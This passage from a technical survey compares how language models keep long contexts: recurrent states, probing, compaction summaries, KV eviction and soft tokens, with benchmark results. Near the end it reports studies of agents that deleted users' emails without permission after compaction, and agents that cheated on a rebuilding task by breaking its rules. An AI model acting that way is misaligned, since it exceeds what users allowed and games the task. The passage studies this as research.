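The result of an intervention also depends on the size of the component tested. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of the Address block's three layers redirected no answers, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. A researcher testing one layer at a time would have missed the block's role. In Qwen3.5-27B, testing one block at a time has the same problem. Transplanting any single block did not redirect retrieval, but transplanting several together redirected 98% of answers. Removing all of those blocks left accuracy at 100%.

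### What the recurrent state carries

The transplants described so far moved a block's output, which could have come from the current token instead of from memory. To test the recurrent state itself, Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts up to the second-to-last token. They copied the Address block's three states from one run into the other, then let the receiving run process its own prompt's last token. This redirected 99% of answers in Qwen3.5-9B.

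Two controls support this result. Copying the states of the Encode block, or of the block just before the Address block, redirected no answers. Replacing the Address block's input at the last token while leaving its states unchanged also redirected none. The Address block's states therefore contained the information about which entry to retrieve, and the model used it.

The state carried a pointer to a dictionary entry, such as the one for "mango", and the reader still fetched the value "wood" from the KV cache. Because both prompts listed the same dictionary in the same order, the pointer could have encoded either the word "mango" or the entry's position. Shuffling the dictionary in one prompt would distinguish the two.

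A hybrid model may therefore need its linear layers to answer correctly about clause 14.3, even if the 90 days come from the KV cache, because the linear layers can provide the information that the softmax layers use to find the clause. A search of the linear layers' states for "90" might find only a representation of the question.

### Moving a block between model families

Alibaba and IBM trained Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 independently, with different update rules. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address block of one would work in the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' vectors and left both models' weights unchanged. Transplanting only the block's output at the last token redirected 83 to 99% of answers.

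They then installed the donor's whole block, so that the block itself processed the receiving model's text. The table compares this with three controls: removing the original block, replacing the original block with a linear map applied to each token separately, and installing the donor block with its attention outputs set to zero.

| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map | Donor without attention | Full donor block |
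|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0 1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 4.0 1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0 7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0 7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

In the last row, Zeng and colleagues truncated the receiving model after layer 19 so that later layers couldn't compensate. The intact model scored 75% under the same condition, so this transfer mostly failed. They attribute the failure to the way Granite 4.0 7B splits the computation between two blocks separated by a softmax layer.

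The other three transfers worked well, and the controls show that the linear maps alone don't account for this. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 store information according to different rules, so there is no reason to expect the individual numbers in their states to match, but their blocks seem to perform the same function. For interpretability, comparing components' functions across models is therefore more promising than comparing the contents of their states.

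### The state sink in Mamba-2

A probe can also pick out components that matter for a reason other than the one it measures. One example involves the state sink, a tendency of Mamba's gates to open unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line. It is named after the attention sinks of transformers but has a different cause, since Mamba's gates, unlike attention weights, don't have to add up to one.

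In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) used a probe to select 254 of the 5,120 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The gates of these heads responded to the start of a text but not to the other kinds of token tested. Deleting the heads' outputs raised the model's loss by 1.7 nats on the first eight tokens and by 7.3 nats on predicting a new line. (Each added nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.) But overriding the way the gates respond to each token changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats.

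Gates mattered less here than in the phonebook study, where they determined whether Mamba-2 retrieved a number, but the two experiments used different interventions and tasks. Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of every head at ten crucial tokens and measured retrieval. Jiang and Zhang changed about 5% of the heads, left each gate's learned default setting in place, and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. Gates probably matter a great deal when the model has to retain information from one token across thousands of others, and much less when it needs only recent context.

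The selected heads also weren't the only ones that mattered. Jiang and Zhang ranked heads by raw activation to get another list of 254, which shared only 13 heads with the first. Deleting the heads on this list did at least as much damage, so either list alone could have been mistaken for the circuit. On the start-of-text test, nearly all of the damage from the second list came from the 13 shared heads. For new lines, the unshared heads in both lists contributed. In a smaller Mamba-2 model, only the unshared heads from the activation list did more damage than random heads when deleted.

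The first version of the study, *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026), made the stronger claim that a small group of heads carries out the computation and a larger group only detects boundaries. The revision drops that interpretation. The larger group had seemed special because its responses to text starts and new lines were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.9), but random groups of heads at the same depths reached 0.82 to 0.86.

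In texts of 1,024 tokens, deleting the 254 heads also reduced success at finding a hidden sentence from 30 out of 30 to 0. Deleting a random set of the same size, or other heads with high gate activity, left all 30 successes intact, so the effect depends on which heads are deleted.

It may still not be a memory failure. The loss on each answer token rose by about 9.7 nats, which divides the token's probability by roughly 16,000. A model that had only forgotten the sentence would still make plausible guesses, so a rise this large suggests that the deletion also disrupted the model's ability to produce sensible text, much as removing the Encode block did in Qwen3.5-9B.

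### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

Many studies follow up a probe by deleting the direction it found and measuring whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this doesn't test whether the model needs the information, because the information usually survives the deletion.

Suppose a layer stores the number *y* twice, as the vector (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, *y*). The original probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry. The model can too, unless its later layers use only the first entry, in which case it fails even though *y* is still stored. Neither result shows whether the model needs *y*.

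Jiang trained small models to track a changing quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. Probes read this quantity from the residual stream, so the results concern what the layers pass on and don't describe the recurrent state directly. In one Mamba model, a probe read the quantity with 98.7% accuracy before the deletion, and a new probe trained afterwards scored 98.8%.

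The remedy is to keep deleting directions and retraining the probe until it does no better than chance. This often reversed the conclusion drawn from deleting a single direction. On the odd-or-even task and another tracking task, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced their above-chance accuracy by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 3.9%.

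In a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the full deletion lowered performance on the odd-or-even task by 89%, while random deletion lowered it by 1.3%. But in most of the pretrained cases, the experiment reached its limit of 256 directions before removing all readable traces.

Even this test can mislead. In one of the small Mamba models, removing 23 directions from the last layer's output reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the model still solved the task perfectly well. Only normalisation and the output step follow that layer, so the information must still have been there in a form that linear probes couldn't detect.

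The same concern applies to Wang and Reid's test of the state lens. They deleted word directions from Mamba-2's states, and its correct answers didn't change. A researcher should train a new probe on the edited states to check whether the words are gone before concluding that the model didn't need them.

Jiang also found that the layer where a quantity is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where deleting it does the most harm. When the pretrained Mamba model tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the probe scored highest at layer 23, at 99.0%. Deleting the probe's direction there lowered performance by less than one percentage point, while doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

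The pattern across layers doesn't show which architecture a model uses, either. On the odd-or-even task, the answer was readable only in the last layer of small Mamba models, but emerged gradually across the layers of transformers. Bracket depth was readable from the first layer in transformers and emerged gradually in Mamba. Jiang says this reversal motivated the study but doesn't claim to explain it.

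### Amplifying an apparent bottleneck

If an intervention improves a model, that seems like good evidence that the researchers understood what was limiting it. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this argument about Mamba in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*. In the 130-million-parameter version, they identified layer 20 as a point where information passes through too few components. They multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 activation components by five and another 155 by two. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

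That is a useful engineering result if it holds up, but it gives little evidence of a bottleneck, because the edit amplifies 77% of the components rather than isolating a few overloaded ones. The reported numbers also conflict. The paper reports Mamba's largest improvement, 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. But in a comparison of layers on the same benchmark, amplifying layer 20 gave 72.5%, exactly the score of the unmodified model. Amplifying other layers lowered the score, so the edit may just do less harm at layer 20.

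The evidence is weakest for long texts. The synthetic retrieval tests used 1,000 tokens, and Mohan and colleagues cut the inputs from LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark, to 256 tokens. Even the unmodified 130-million-parameter model scored 100% on these shortened inputs, which leaves no room for improvement and can't reflect an understanding of long documents.

They also trained a new model, Stable-Mamba, to avoid the bottleneck, and it did better on average. But its design makes seven changes, including a form of sparse attention to the wider text, and they didn't test each one separately. The added attention could explain better retrieval even if layer 20 was never a bottleneck.

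### Circuits for patterns, names and facts

Some studies try to trace a whole computation through Mamba. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) examines induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, a model that has read "Smith 90" predicts "90" when it reads "Smith" again. The paper's interventions indicate that Mamba does this through its short convolution rather than its selective state update. The convolution could plausibly link neighbouring tokens such as "Smith" and "90", but it covers only a few tokens, so it can't carry the pair forward to the later "Smith" on its own.

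The convolution's importance also depends on the task. When Jiang removed it from small Mamba models, accuracy fell by 12.6 points on a task that depends on the order of neighbouring tokens and by 6.8 points on the odd-or-even task. The change on the bracket-depth task was not statistically significant.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used methods developed for transformers to study how Mamba identifies names. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Finding the circuit means working out which layers and token positions carry the names to the end of the sentence. Because these sentences are short, even a complete circuit wouldn't show how the model retains a name over thousands of tokens.

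Other work concerns facts that a model learned in training, such as which city a landmark is in. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced such facts to layers in the middle of Mamba. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues blocked the flow of information from one chosen token to another to follow facts about a sentence's subject through Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Some patterns of information flow differed between models.

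These facts are in the model's weights, and the recurrent state only has to carry them from the subject to the end of a sentence. The 90 days in clause 14.3, however, appear only in the contract, so the state has to keep them for 48,000 tokens. Methods for locating learned facts may still help, but their results don't show where a model stores information from its input.

### From short prompts to the contract

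Patching works best when each token position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Synthetic tasks make this easy, and the experimenter knows exactly where the answer is. But these tasks are short compared with the contract, which has 60,000 tokens. Zeng and colleagues used a dictionary with eight entries, Jiang and Zhang tested retrieval in texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and the 150-entry phonebook that Yarden and colleagues used for most of their work on the Nvidia model probably has two or three thousand tokens.

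The contract does allow a clean version of the experiment, though, because changing 90 to 30 in clause 14.3 gives two texts that differ in one number but have different correct answers to the question about the price rise. An experimenter could run a hybrid model on both texts, stop just before the question, and copy only the recurrent states from the 30-day run into the 90-day run. This would show whether the states can change the answer from "invalid" to "valid". Copying only the KV cache would test the softmax layers' memory in the same way.

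The states and the cache would each come from a real run, but the combination would be unnatural because they would reflect different contracts. The result would show which memory determines the answer when the two disagree, but not that the other memory had lost the number. In a model with backups like those in Qwen3.5-9B, that memory might have been enough to answer the question alone.

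## What can be inspected in explicit token-level compression

Explicit token-level compression leaves words or their positions, so anyone can check whether a detail such as "90 days" in a contract is still there. The numbers in a recurrent state can't be read this way, although copying states between two runs can show which memory determines an answer. With explicit compression, it is harder to tell whether the surviving text has kept its original meaning, why it survived, and whether the model's answer depends on it.

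Suppose clause 14.3 reads in full:

> The Supplier may raise prices only after giving 90 days' written notice. Email does not count as written notice.

### Deleting words

The LLMLingua methods shorten a prompt by deleting tokens. The first version used a small language model to measure how predictable each token was from the preceding text, and removed the most predictable ones. *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu et al., 2024) argues that predictability is a poor measure of importance, especially when the model sees only the preceding text, and instead trains a classifier to decide which tokens to keep.

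GPT-4 shortened meeting transcripts, with instructions to delete unimportant words and change nothing else. It received at most 512 tokens at a time, because it cut too much from longer texts. A program then matched each shortened text to its original and labelled every original word "preserve" or "discard". A classifier learned to predict these labels from the text on both sides of a word. To compress a new text, the method keeps the words with the highest "preserve" probabilities, in their original order.

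Pan and colleagues say this guarantees faithfulness, because no word can appear that wasn't in the source. But an unlucky deletion could turn clause 14.3 into this:

> Supplier raise prices 90 days' written notice. Email count written notice.

Every word in the compressed version comes from the original. A program can compare the two versions and list exactly which words were removed, including "only after" and "does not". But the deletions reversed the meaning of the second sentence, and a reader without the original would probably conclude that email is acceptable.

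In one example from the training data, an agenda item recommended three resolutions: joining the Victory Pace program, joining the California First program, and including certain properties in the California Hero program. GPT-4's shortened version kept the words "three resolutions" but listed only the last two. A reader can tell from the shortened version that a resolution is missing, but needs the original to identify it. GPT-4 also changed and reordered words despite its instructions, and sometimes added content. Pan and colleagues therefore calculated what share of the words in each shortened text was absent from the original, and discarded the 5% of examples with the highest share.

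The classifier's probabilities show how strongly it favoured keeping each word, but not why. They also reflect what GPT-4 kept when it compressed meeting transcripts, which may not be what a reader needs to answer a question about a contract. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran LLMLingua-2 on histories of about 100,000 tokens, each with one user instruction near the start that was meant to apply throughout. None of the instructions was recognisable in the compressed text.

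### Keeping whole passages

The method that Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025 keeps larger units, so the grammar within each unit survives. It divides the document into numbered units and groups them under headings. A small ranking model then scores each group against the user's question, using the heading and a representative snippet. A program takes the best-scoring groups that fit a token budget, fetches their original words and puts them back in document order.

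Copying retained sentences word for word prevents "90 days" from becoming "60 days" and "not" from dropping out. But the method could still keep the first sentence of clause 14.3 and omit the second, which contains the rule about email. Comparing the result with the contract would show the omission immediately, because the unit numbers would skip.

An inspector can also see part of the reason for each choice from the score, heading and snippet. If the heading is "Commercial terms" and the snippet doesn't mention notice, the ranker may well pass over the clause. The headings depend on how accurately the model identifies the document's structure, which is far from reliable. On 248 documents whose structure people had annotated, Zhou and colleagues' method was 49.6% accurate, and the best general-purpose model they tested reached 43.2%.

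### Rewriting the text as a summary

A summary can contain words and claims that were never in the source. Summaries are now common in AI agents, programs in which a language model works through many steps using tools. When the record of a session gets too long, the software has the model summarise it, discards the record and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model never sees the discarded information again during the session.

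The instructions for such a summary are readable too. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Under these instructions, a summary should include progress and decisions, constraints and user preferences, remaining steps, and critical data. An inspector can check a summary against this list, but can't see how the model determined which data were critical.

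Suppose the model summarises clause 14.3 as follows:

> Price rises require 90 days' written notice, which may be sent by email.

Comparing words no longer isolates the error, so someone has to compare each statement with the contract to catch it. By the measure that Pan and colleagues used to filter their data, 7 of the incorrect summary's 13 words (54%) are absent from the original. A correct summary, with "may not be sent by email", has 7 absent words out of 14 (50%). The version above that was made by deleting words scores 0%, although it is just as misleading as the incorrect summary.

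Omissions are a separate problem. Zahn and Chana (2026) argue in *Facts as First Class Objects* that summaries favour general patterns, so they lose specific numbers, exceptions and edge cases first. For example, a summary might record that a drug works against several related enzymes but omit the figures for how well it works against each. Clause 14.3 is at risk because it contains both a number and an exception.

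### What models leave out of their own summaries

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) studied summaries that frontier models wrote for their own later use. In one task, the models had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet, or submitting anything derived from the original. These rules appeared only in the first message, so after compaction a model could see them only if its summary repeated them.

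Although the instructions explicitly asked for constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to each summary building on the previous one, so a lost rule never comes back. That is surely part of the reason, but the models that compact most often also produce most of the late summaries. If many of those came from GPT-5.3-Codex, which drops almost everything, the average would rise even if no individual model got worse.

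Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions with real users, in which another model identified 269 constraints. The next summary left out 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what not to touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what is needed to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions.

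Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. When they inserted 15 invented constraints into long histories, compaction preserved only 17% on average. Some of these histories joined separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser might have taken an old instruction to apply only to its original conversation. But even with 126 constraints from real software issues, the best method kept only 28.6%. Most of the models they tested were smaller than the frontier models, which may account for much of the difference from the 81% that survived in the sessions with real users.

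In one set of tests, summaries kept about 90% of constraints from histories of 10,000 tokens, but this share fell as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens and the summaries stayed roughly the same length. Wang and colleagues got much better results by having a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a separate list, which kept more than 90% of them. Models can evidently recognise constraints, but often leave them out when they have to fit a whole session into one summary.

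Both studies record whether a constraint survived. They don't measure how often a summary adds a false claim, such as permission to send notice by email.

### Notes that a model rewrites as it reads

Some systems keep running notes instead of summarising everything at once. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens while keeping notes of at most 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, the model replaces its notes with new ones based on the question, the old notes and the new text. At the end, it answers from the question and the notes alone.

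The contract would fill 12 chunks. Clause 14.3 is in the third, so the 90-day figure would have to remain through nine more rewrites. An inspector who saved every version could find the rewrite that dropped it. A recurrent state doesn't allow this, because later writes can degrade a fact gradually.

*MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to agents that search for information. At each turn, the model receives only the question and its notes, not earlier search results or reasoning. It then runs a search and rewrites the notes to include what it found. The notes are free text and needn't record which page a fact came from, so an inspector needs the saved search results to trace it.

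Both systems use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depends on the final answer (and, in MemSearcher, on its format), not on the accuracy of the notes. If the notes wrongly give the notice period as 75 days, the model still correctly answers that the price rise was invalid, because the letter arrived 61 days before it. Training then reinforces the false note.

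The notes usually keep what the question requires. The 14-billion-parameter version of MemAgent answered 80.5% of questions correctly on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, for which it rewrites its notes about 700 times. But the model knows the question from the start, so its notes may be a poor record for anyone with a different question.

### Evicting entries from the KV cache

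With eviction, the model computes cache entries for the contract as usual, and a rule then deletes some of them. Salle and colleagues mention three approaches. Heavy-hitter eviction deletes the entries that have received the least total attention. Another approach keeps the most recent tokens and the attention sinks at the start of the text. Query-aware selection keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last part of the prompt.

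No other clause refers to clause 14.3, so its entries may receive little attention while the model reads the next 48,000 tokens. Heavy-hitter eviction could therefore delete them before the question arrives. Query-aware selection would be more likely to keep them if the question is already at the end of the prompt, but it might delete entries needed to answer the user's next question.

An inspector can print the words at the surviving positions and can also work out why each was kept more easily than with a summary, because anyone with the attention weights can repeat the calculation. The calculation doesn't explain why the model gave an entry so much attention, and a high total may only indicate an attention sink.

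Each key-value head may also keep its own list of tokens. Llama-3-70B has eight of these heads in each of its 80 layers, so it would have 640 lists, and the number 90 may appear in some but not in others.

The printed words don't fully describe the surviving entries either. DeLise and Cromelin's secret-code experiment showed that an entry can retain context from text no longer in the cache, so the entry for "notice" may still contain the number after the entry for "90" has been evicted. Changing the printed list doesn't affect the model, so an edit still requires recomputing the cache or altering the vectors directly.

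### Soft tokens

A person can count soft tokens but not read them. A language model usually produces them by processing a text followed by a few learned vectors. Attention adds information from the text to these vectors, and their values after the last layer become the soft tokens.

*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan et al., February 2026) examined how the soft tokens of one such compressor, ICAE, divide a text among themselves. The tokens' attention patterns were highly correlated. Many drew on the same conspicuous words, while other parts of the text received little attention from any of them. Each token's attention weights sum to one separately, so nothing in the design makes the tokens attend to different parts of the text. Thirty-two soft tokens for the contract might all cover the parties and the price list, with none covering clause 14.3.

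Attention shows where a soft token gathered information but not what it kept, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the tokens are redundant. Two other results make a loss of information more plausible. Among several compressors, those whose soft tokens made the original text harder to reconstruct also gave worse answers. Ye and colleagues also trained a separate small compressor on each layer's hidden states, and the final layer gave the worst results, although standard compressors take their soft tokens from that layer.

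Their alternative leaves the language model unchanged and calculates a table $\Pi$, which specifies how much each text token *t* contributes to each of *K* soft tokens. The table has to satisfy

$$\sum_k \Pi_{t,k}=\rho_t,\qquad \sum_t \Pi_{t,k}=\frac{1}{K}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's share of the total, which the method predicts from the text. Every soft token has to receive the same amount. With 32 soft tokens, each needs about 3.1% of the total, so a text token with a share of 2% can't fill even one. This limits crowding and gives an inspector a list of sources for every soft token. But the vectors at those source positions already contain context from other tokens, as cache entries do.

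In *One Token per Multimodal Evidence*, Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2026) turn each passage or image into a single vector and discard the original. An inspector knows which item each vector came from. To preserve some interpretability, they also train a decoder that can roughly rebuild the text. As with the decoders for Mamba's states, a fluent reconstruction may contain guesses, and nobody can check a detail such as "60 days" because the original is gone. The benefit of the method is that the answering model has fewer tokens to process. It may not save storage for text, since Zheng and colleagues note that the vectors take up more space than short passages.

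He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, combine soft tokens with ordinary ones. Their method runs on hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-9B and compresses text that an agent receives from its tools. It uses the Gated DeltaNet states to decide which tokens to merge, by measuring how much of a token's value the state fails to predict:

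$$\chi_i=\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(v_i-\alpha_i S_{i-1}^\top k_i)}{\mathrm{RMS}(v_i)}$$

The root mean square (RMS) measures the typical size of a vector's entries. In the earlier example with overlapping keys, the state returned 5.4 for a key whose new value was 10, so without decay $\chi$ would be 0.46. If $\chi$ is low and the state can still return the value at the end of the passage, the method may average the token's vector with others to form a soft token.

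Numbers and identifiers that the method recognises remain ordinary tokens, and accuracy fell sharply without this protection. In the contract, "90" would probably remain a readable token while the words around it were compressed into soft tokens, so an inspector would see the number without knowing what it counts.

### Whether the model relies on what it kept

The table applies the four questions to each method.

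| Method | Decoding | Tracing | Test of use | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | Readable, but grammar may be lost | Exact word positions | Change a word and rerun | Easy |
| Passage selection | Original wording | Exact unit numbers | Remove a passage and rerun | Easy |
| Summary or notes | Readable, but possibly false | Requires a search of the source | Change a statement and rerun | Easy |
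| KV eviction | Words at surviving positions, but not the entries' full content | Exact positions, mixed content | Delete entries and rerun | Requires recomputing or altering vectors |
| Soft tokens | Requires a decoder | At best a known passage or list of sources | Remove a token and rerun | No reliable way to change one fact |

The direct way to test whether a model uses its compressed memory is to change the memory and rerun the model. Reading the text can't show this for any of these methods. The test is easiest with notes like MemAgent's, because the model answers from the question and the notes alone. An inspector can change a number in the notes, for example from 90 to 30, and rerun only the last step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have relied on another note or on what it learned in training.

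The result of an easy edit can still be unpredictable, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without the user's permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for permission. In the other two, the summary included the instruction but the agent didn't follow it.

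They then repeated the test with the same summaries but restated the instruction in the user's next message. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one example session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. Restating the instruction would leave this altered task description in the summary.

A rule's absence from a summary doesn't necessarily explain later misconduct. In the program-rebuilding runs of Salle and colleagues, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause some omissions, because a model that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in its summary.

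## Benchmark comparisons of implicit and explicit compression

Explicit compression produces a memory that people can check more easily than a recurrent state or a set of soft tokens. Models answer less accurately with it than with implicit compression on some tasks but not others, and few studies compare the two under the same conditions.

### What the benchmarks measure

RULER includes three needle tests, in which a model has to give a detail from one sentence hidden in a long text. The text is repeated filler sentences in the first test and essays in the other two. The third test asks for a long identifier instead of a number.

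BABILong tests simple reasoning with 20 kinds of question. The facts needed to answer them are hidden in passages from books, so a model might have to find the sentence "Mary travelled to the office" to say where Mary is. Some questions require two or three such facts. LongBench has more realistic tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them.

The question about the price rise falls between a needle test and BABILong, because the model has to find one clause and then compare its 90 days with the 61 days between the letter and the price rise.

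### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison uses the same base model and the same training for every method. Some base models answer better than others even with the full text, and a compressor trained on a benchmark's kind of question has an advantage over one that wasn't.

Comparisons should also give each method the same amount of memory. In the cache of Llama-3-70B, a soft token takes up as much space as an ordinary one. A tenth of the memory the contract needs can therefore hold 6,000 of its original tokens, a 6,000-token summary or 6,000 soft tokens. But token counts are misleading when methods store numbers at different precisions. *QEvict* (2026) keeps older cache entries at low precision, such as two bits per number, instead of deleting them. A two-bit number takes an eighth of the space of a 16-bit one, so many more tokens fit into the same budget. With 20% of the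 full cache's memory, *QEvict* scored 46.4 on 12 LongBench tasks with a Llama model, against 44.0 for the best method that deletes entries permanently. With 5%, its lead grew to 9.7 points.

Memory use also changes over time. A method that computes cache entries for the whole input and then deletes 90% of them briefly needs as much memory as the full cache. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) proposes the KV footprint, which accounts for how many entries a method stores and for how long. By this measure, earlier eviction methods have high peak memory.

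Methods also differ in whether they have access to the question before compressing the text. Benchmarks often put the question at the end of the prompt, which gives query-aware eviction an advantage over a compressor that processes the text without the question.

Models can also answer some questions without the text. In a set of six short reading tests, Qwen3-8B scored 74.3 with the text and 23.1 without it. Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, correct for this with a normalised score:

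$$\frac{M_{\text{compressed}}-M_{\text{none}}}{M_{\text{full}}-M_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *M* is the model's score with the compressed text, with no text or with the full text. If Qwen3-8B scored 48.7 with a compressor's text, the compressor would get 50%, although 48.7 is about two thirds of the full-text score. Feldman and Artzi also don't count an answer as right just because it contains the correct words, since a model could then get any question whose answer is a US state right by listing all 50.

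### A short window against retrofitted linear attention

The simplest eviction rule keeps only the most recent tokens and the first four, which act as attention sinks. *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, published in August 2026, compares this rule with linear attention retrofitted to the same base models. The eviction rule requires no further training.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the first needle test, with texts of 4,000 tokens. With full attention, the model scored 100%.

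| Window size | Window with four initial tokens | LoLCATs | Liger-GLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 256 | 14.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 512 | 19.0% | 8.8% | 0% |

LoLCATs and Liger-GLA each combine linear attention with a window of the size shown, so they had a recurrent state in addition to the window and still did worse. Their developers retrained them on only 20 to 40 million tokens, which may not be enough to learn to use a new kind of memory. The retrofitted models' scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in the test set-up could also explain part of the gap.

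The window alone scores poorly. A 512-token window covers about an eighth of the text, so if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, the model can see it directly in roughly 12.5% of cases. The remaining 6.5 points of the score may come from information that the layers relayed from outside the window.

On the first five BABILong tasks, with 256-token windows, the retrofitted model matched the plain window on the shortest texts but fell behind as the texts got longer.

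| Length of input | Window with four initial tokens | LoLCATs | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 55% | 56% | 74% |
| 1,000 tokens | 20% | 22% | 70% |
| 2,000 tokens | 19% | 10% | 67% |
| 4,000 tokens | 15% | 3% | 60% |

The QRWKV models are retrofits that received more training, on 350 to 700 million tokens. On inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, they came closer to the window and sometimes beat it.

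| Base model and memory | LongBench | RULER | BABILong, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full attention | 36.5 | 98.6 | 62.2 |
| Same model, 512-token window | 17.2 | 22.7 | 43.6 |
| Same model, QRWKV7 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, full attention | 37.9 | 99.9 | 72.6 |
| Same model, 512-token window | 17.4 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| Same model, QRWKV6 | 27.3 | 19.3 | 39.4 |

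Among the fixed-memory methods, the 512-token window had the best average for all five base models in this part of the study. But QRWKV7 did better on BABILong with the smaller model above, and QRWKV6 led by ten points on LongBench with the larger one. Every method lost most of the base model's accuracy on RULER.

BABILong scores at this length are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 43.3% with a window of only 64 tokens, probably because many of the 20 tasks have few possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 10.1% with full attention, so compression could not lower its score by much.

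The comparison doesn't hold memory fixed either. In the paper's measurements, the 64-token window used the least memory, linear attention used more, and the 512-token window, which did best on the longer tests, used the most.

Models with small windows perform poorly when they have to write out several steps of working. With a 64-token window, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K maths problems fell from 75.6% to zero, presumably because the whole problem no longer fit in the window as the model worked. With a 512-token window it scored 41.7%, compared with 29.6% for QRWKV7.

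Yet the 64-token window preserved 99% of full attention's average score on six short tests of knowledge and common sense. Researchers have often judged retrofitted models by such tests, but a high score is weak evidence of a good memory, since a method limited to 64 tokens can achieve one. The QwQ-32B results also look like a mistake, because every score with the window is identical to the score with full attention. In the other ten base models, the window lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Excluding QwQ-32B lowers the average share of MMLU accuracy preserved only slightly, from 93.2% to about 92.5%.

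The paper excludes hybrids with full attention and does not test eviction rules that select tokens by attention score. It makes a good case against low-compute conversion to pure linear attention, but provides much less evidence about linear attention in general.

### Linear attention trained from scratch

*Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for models trained from scratch. With states of equal size, linear attention predicted text better than window attention at every context length and amount of training computation tested.

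In one of these comparisons, the window was 32 tokens long, which takes as much memory as a 64 by 64 state. The window model had 12 layers, so information could in principle travel more than 300 tokens, but text more than about 100 tokens back didn't improve its predictions. That distance is roughly three windows, close to *LT2*'s estimate of how far a relay reaches. The linear model's predictions kept improving with more preceding text, up to the full 1,024 tokens.

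Gelada and colleagues also enlarged the state without adding parameters. Their "power attention" raises the product of query and key to a power, usually two. The result is still linear attention, because a feature map can reproduce the square exactly. For keys with two entries, it is

$$\phi(x_1,x_2)=(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2),\qquad \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=(q\cdot k)^2$$

Squaring separates keys more sharply. In the earlier example with products of 8 and 4, the first key gets four times the weight of the second instead of twice. For keys with 64 entries, the feature map produces 2,080 numbers, so the state is about 32 times larger and takes roughly as much memory as a 1,024-token window. Power attention gained more from earlier text than a window of that length did. In texts of 65,536 tokens, ordinary linear attention gained almost nothing from text more than 2,000 tokens back, while power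 attention used it nearly as well as softmax attention.

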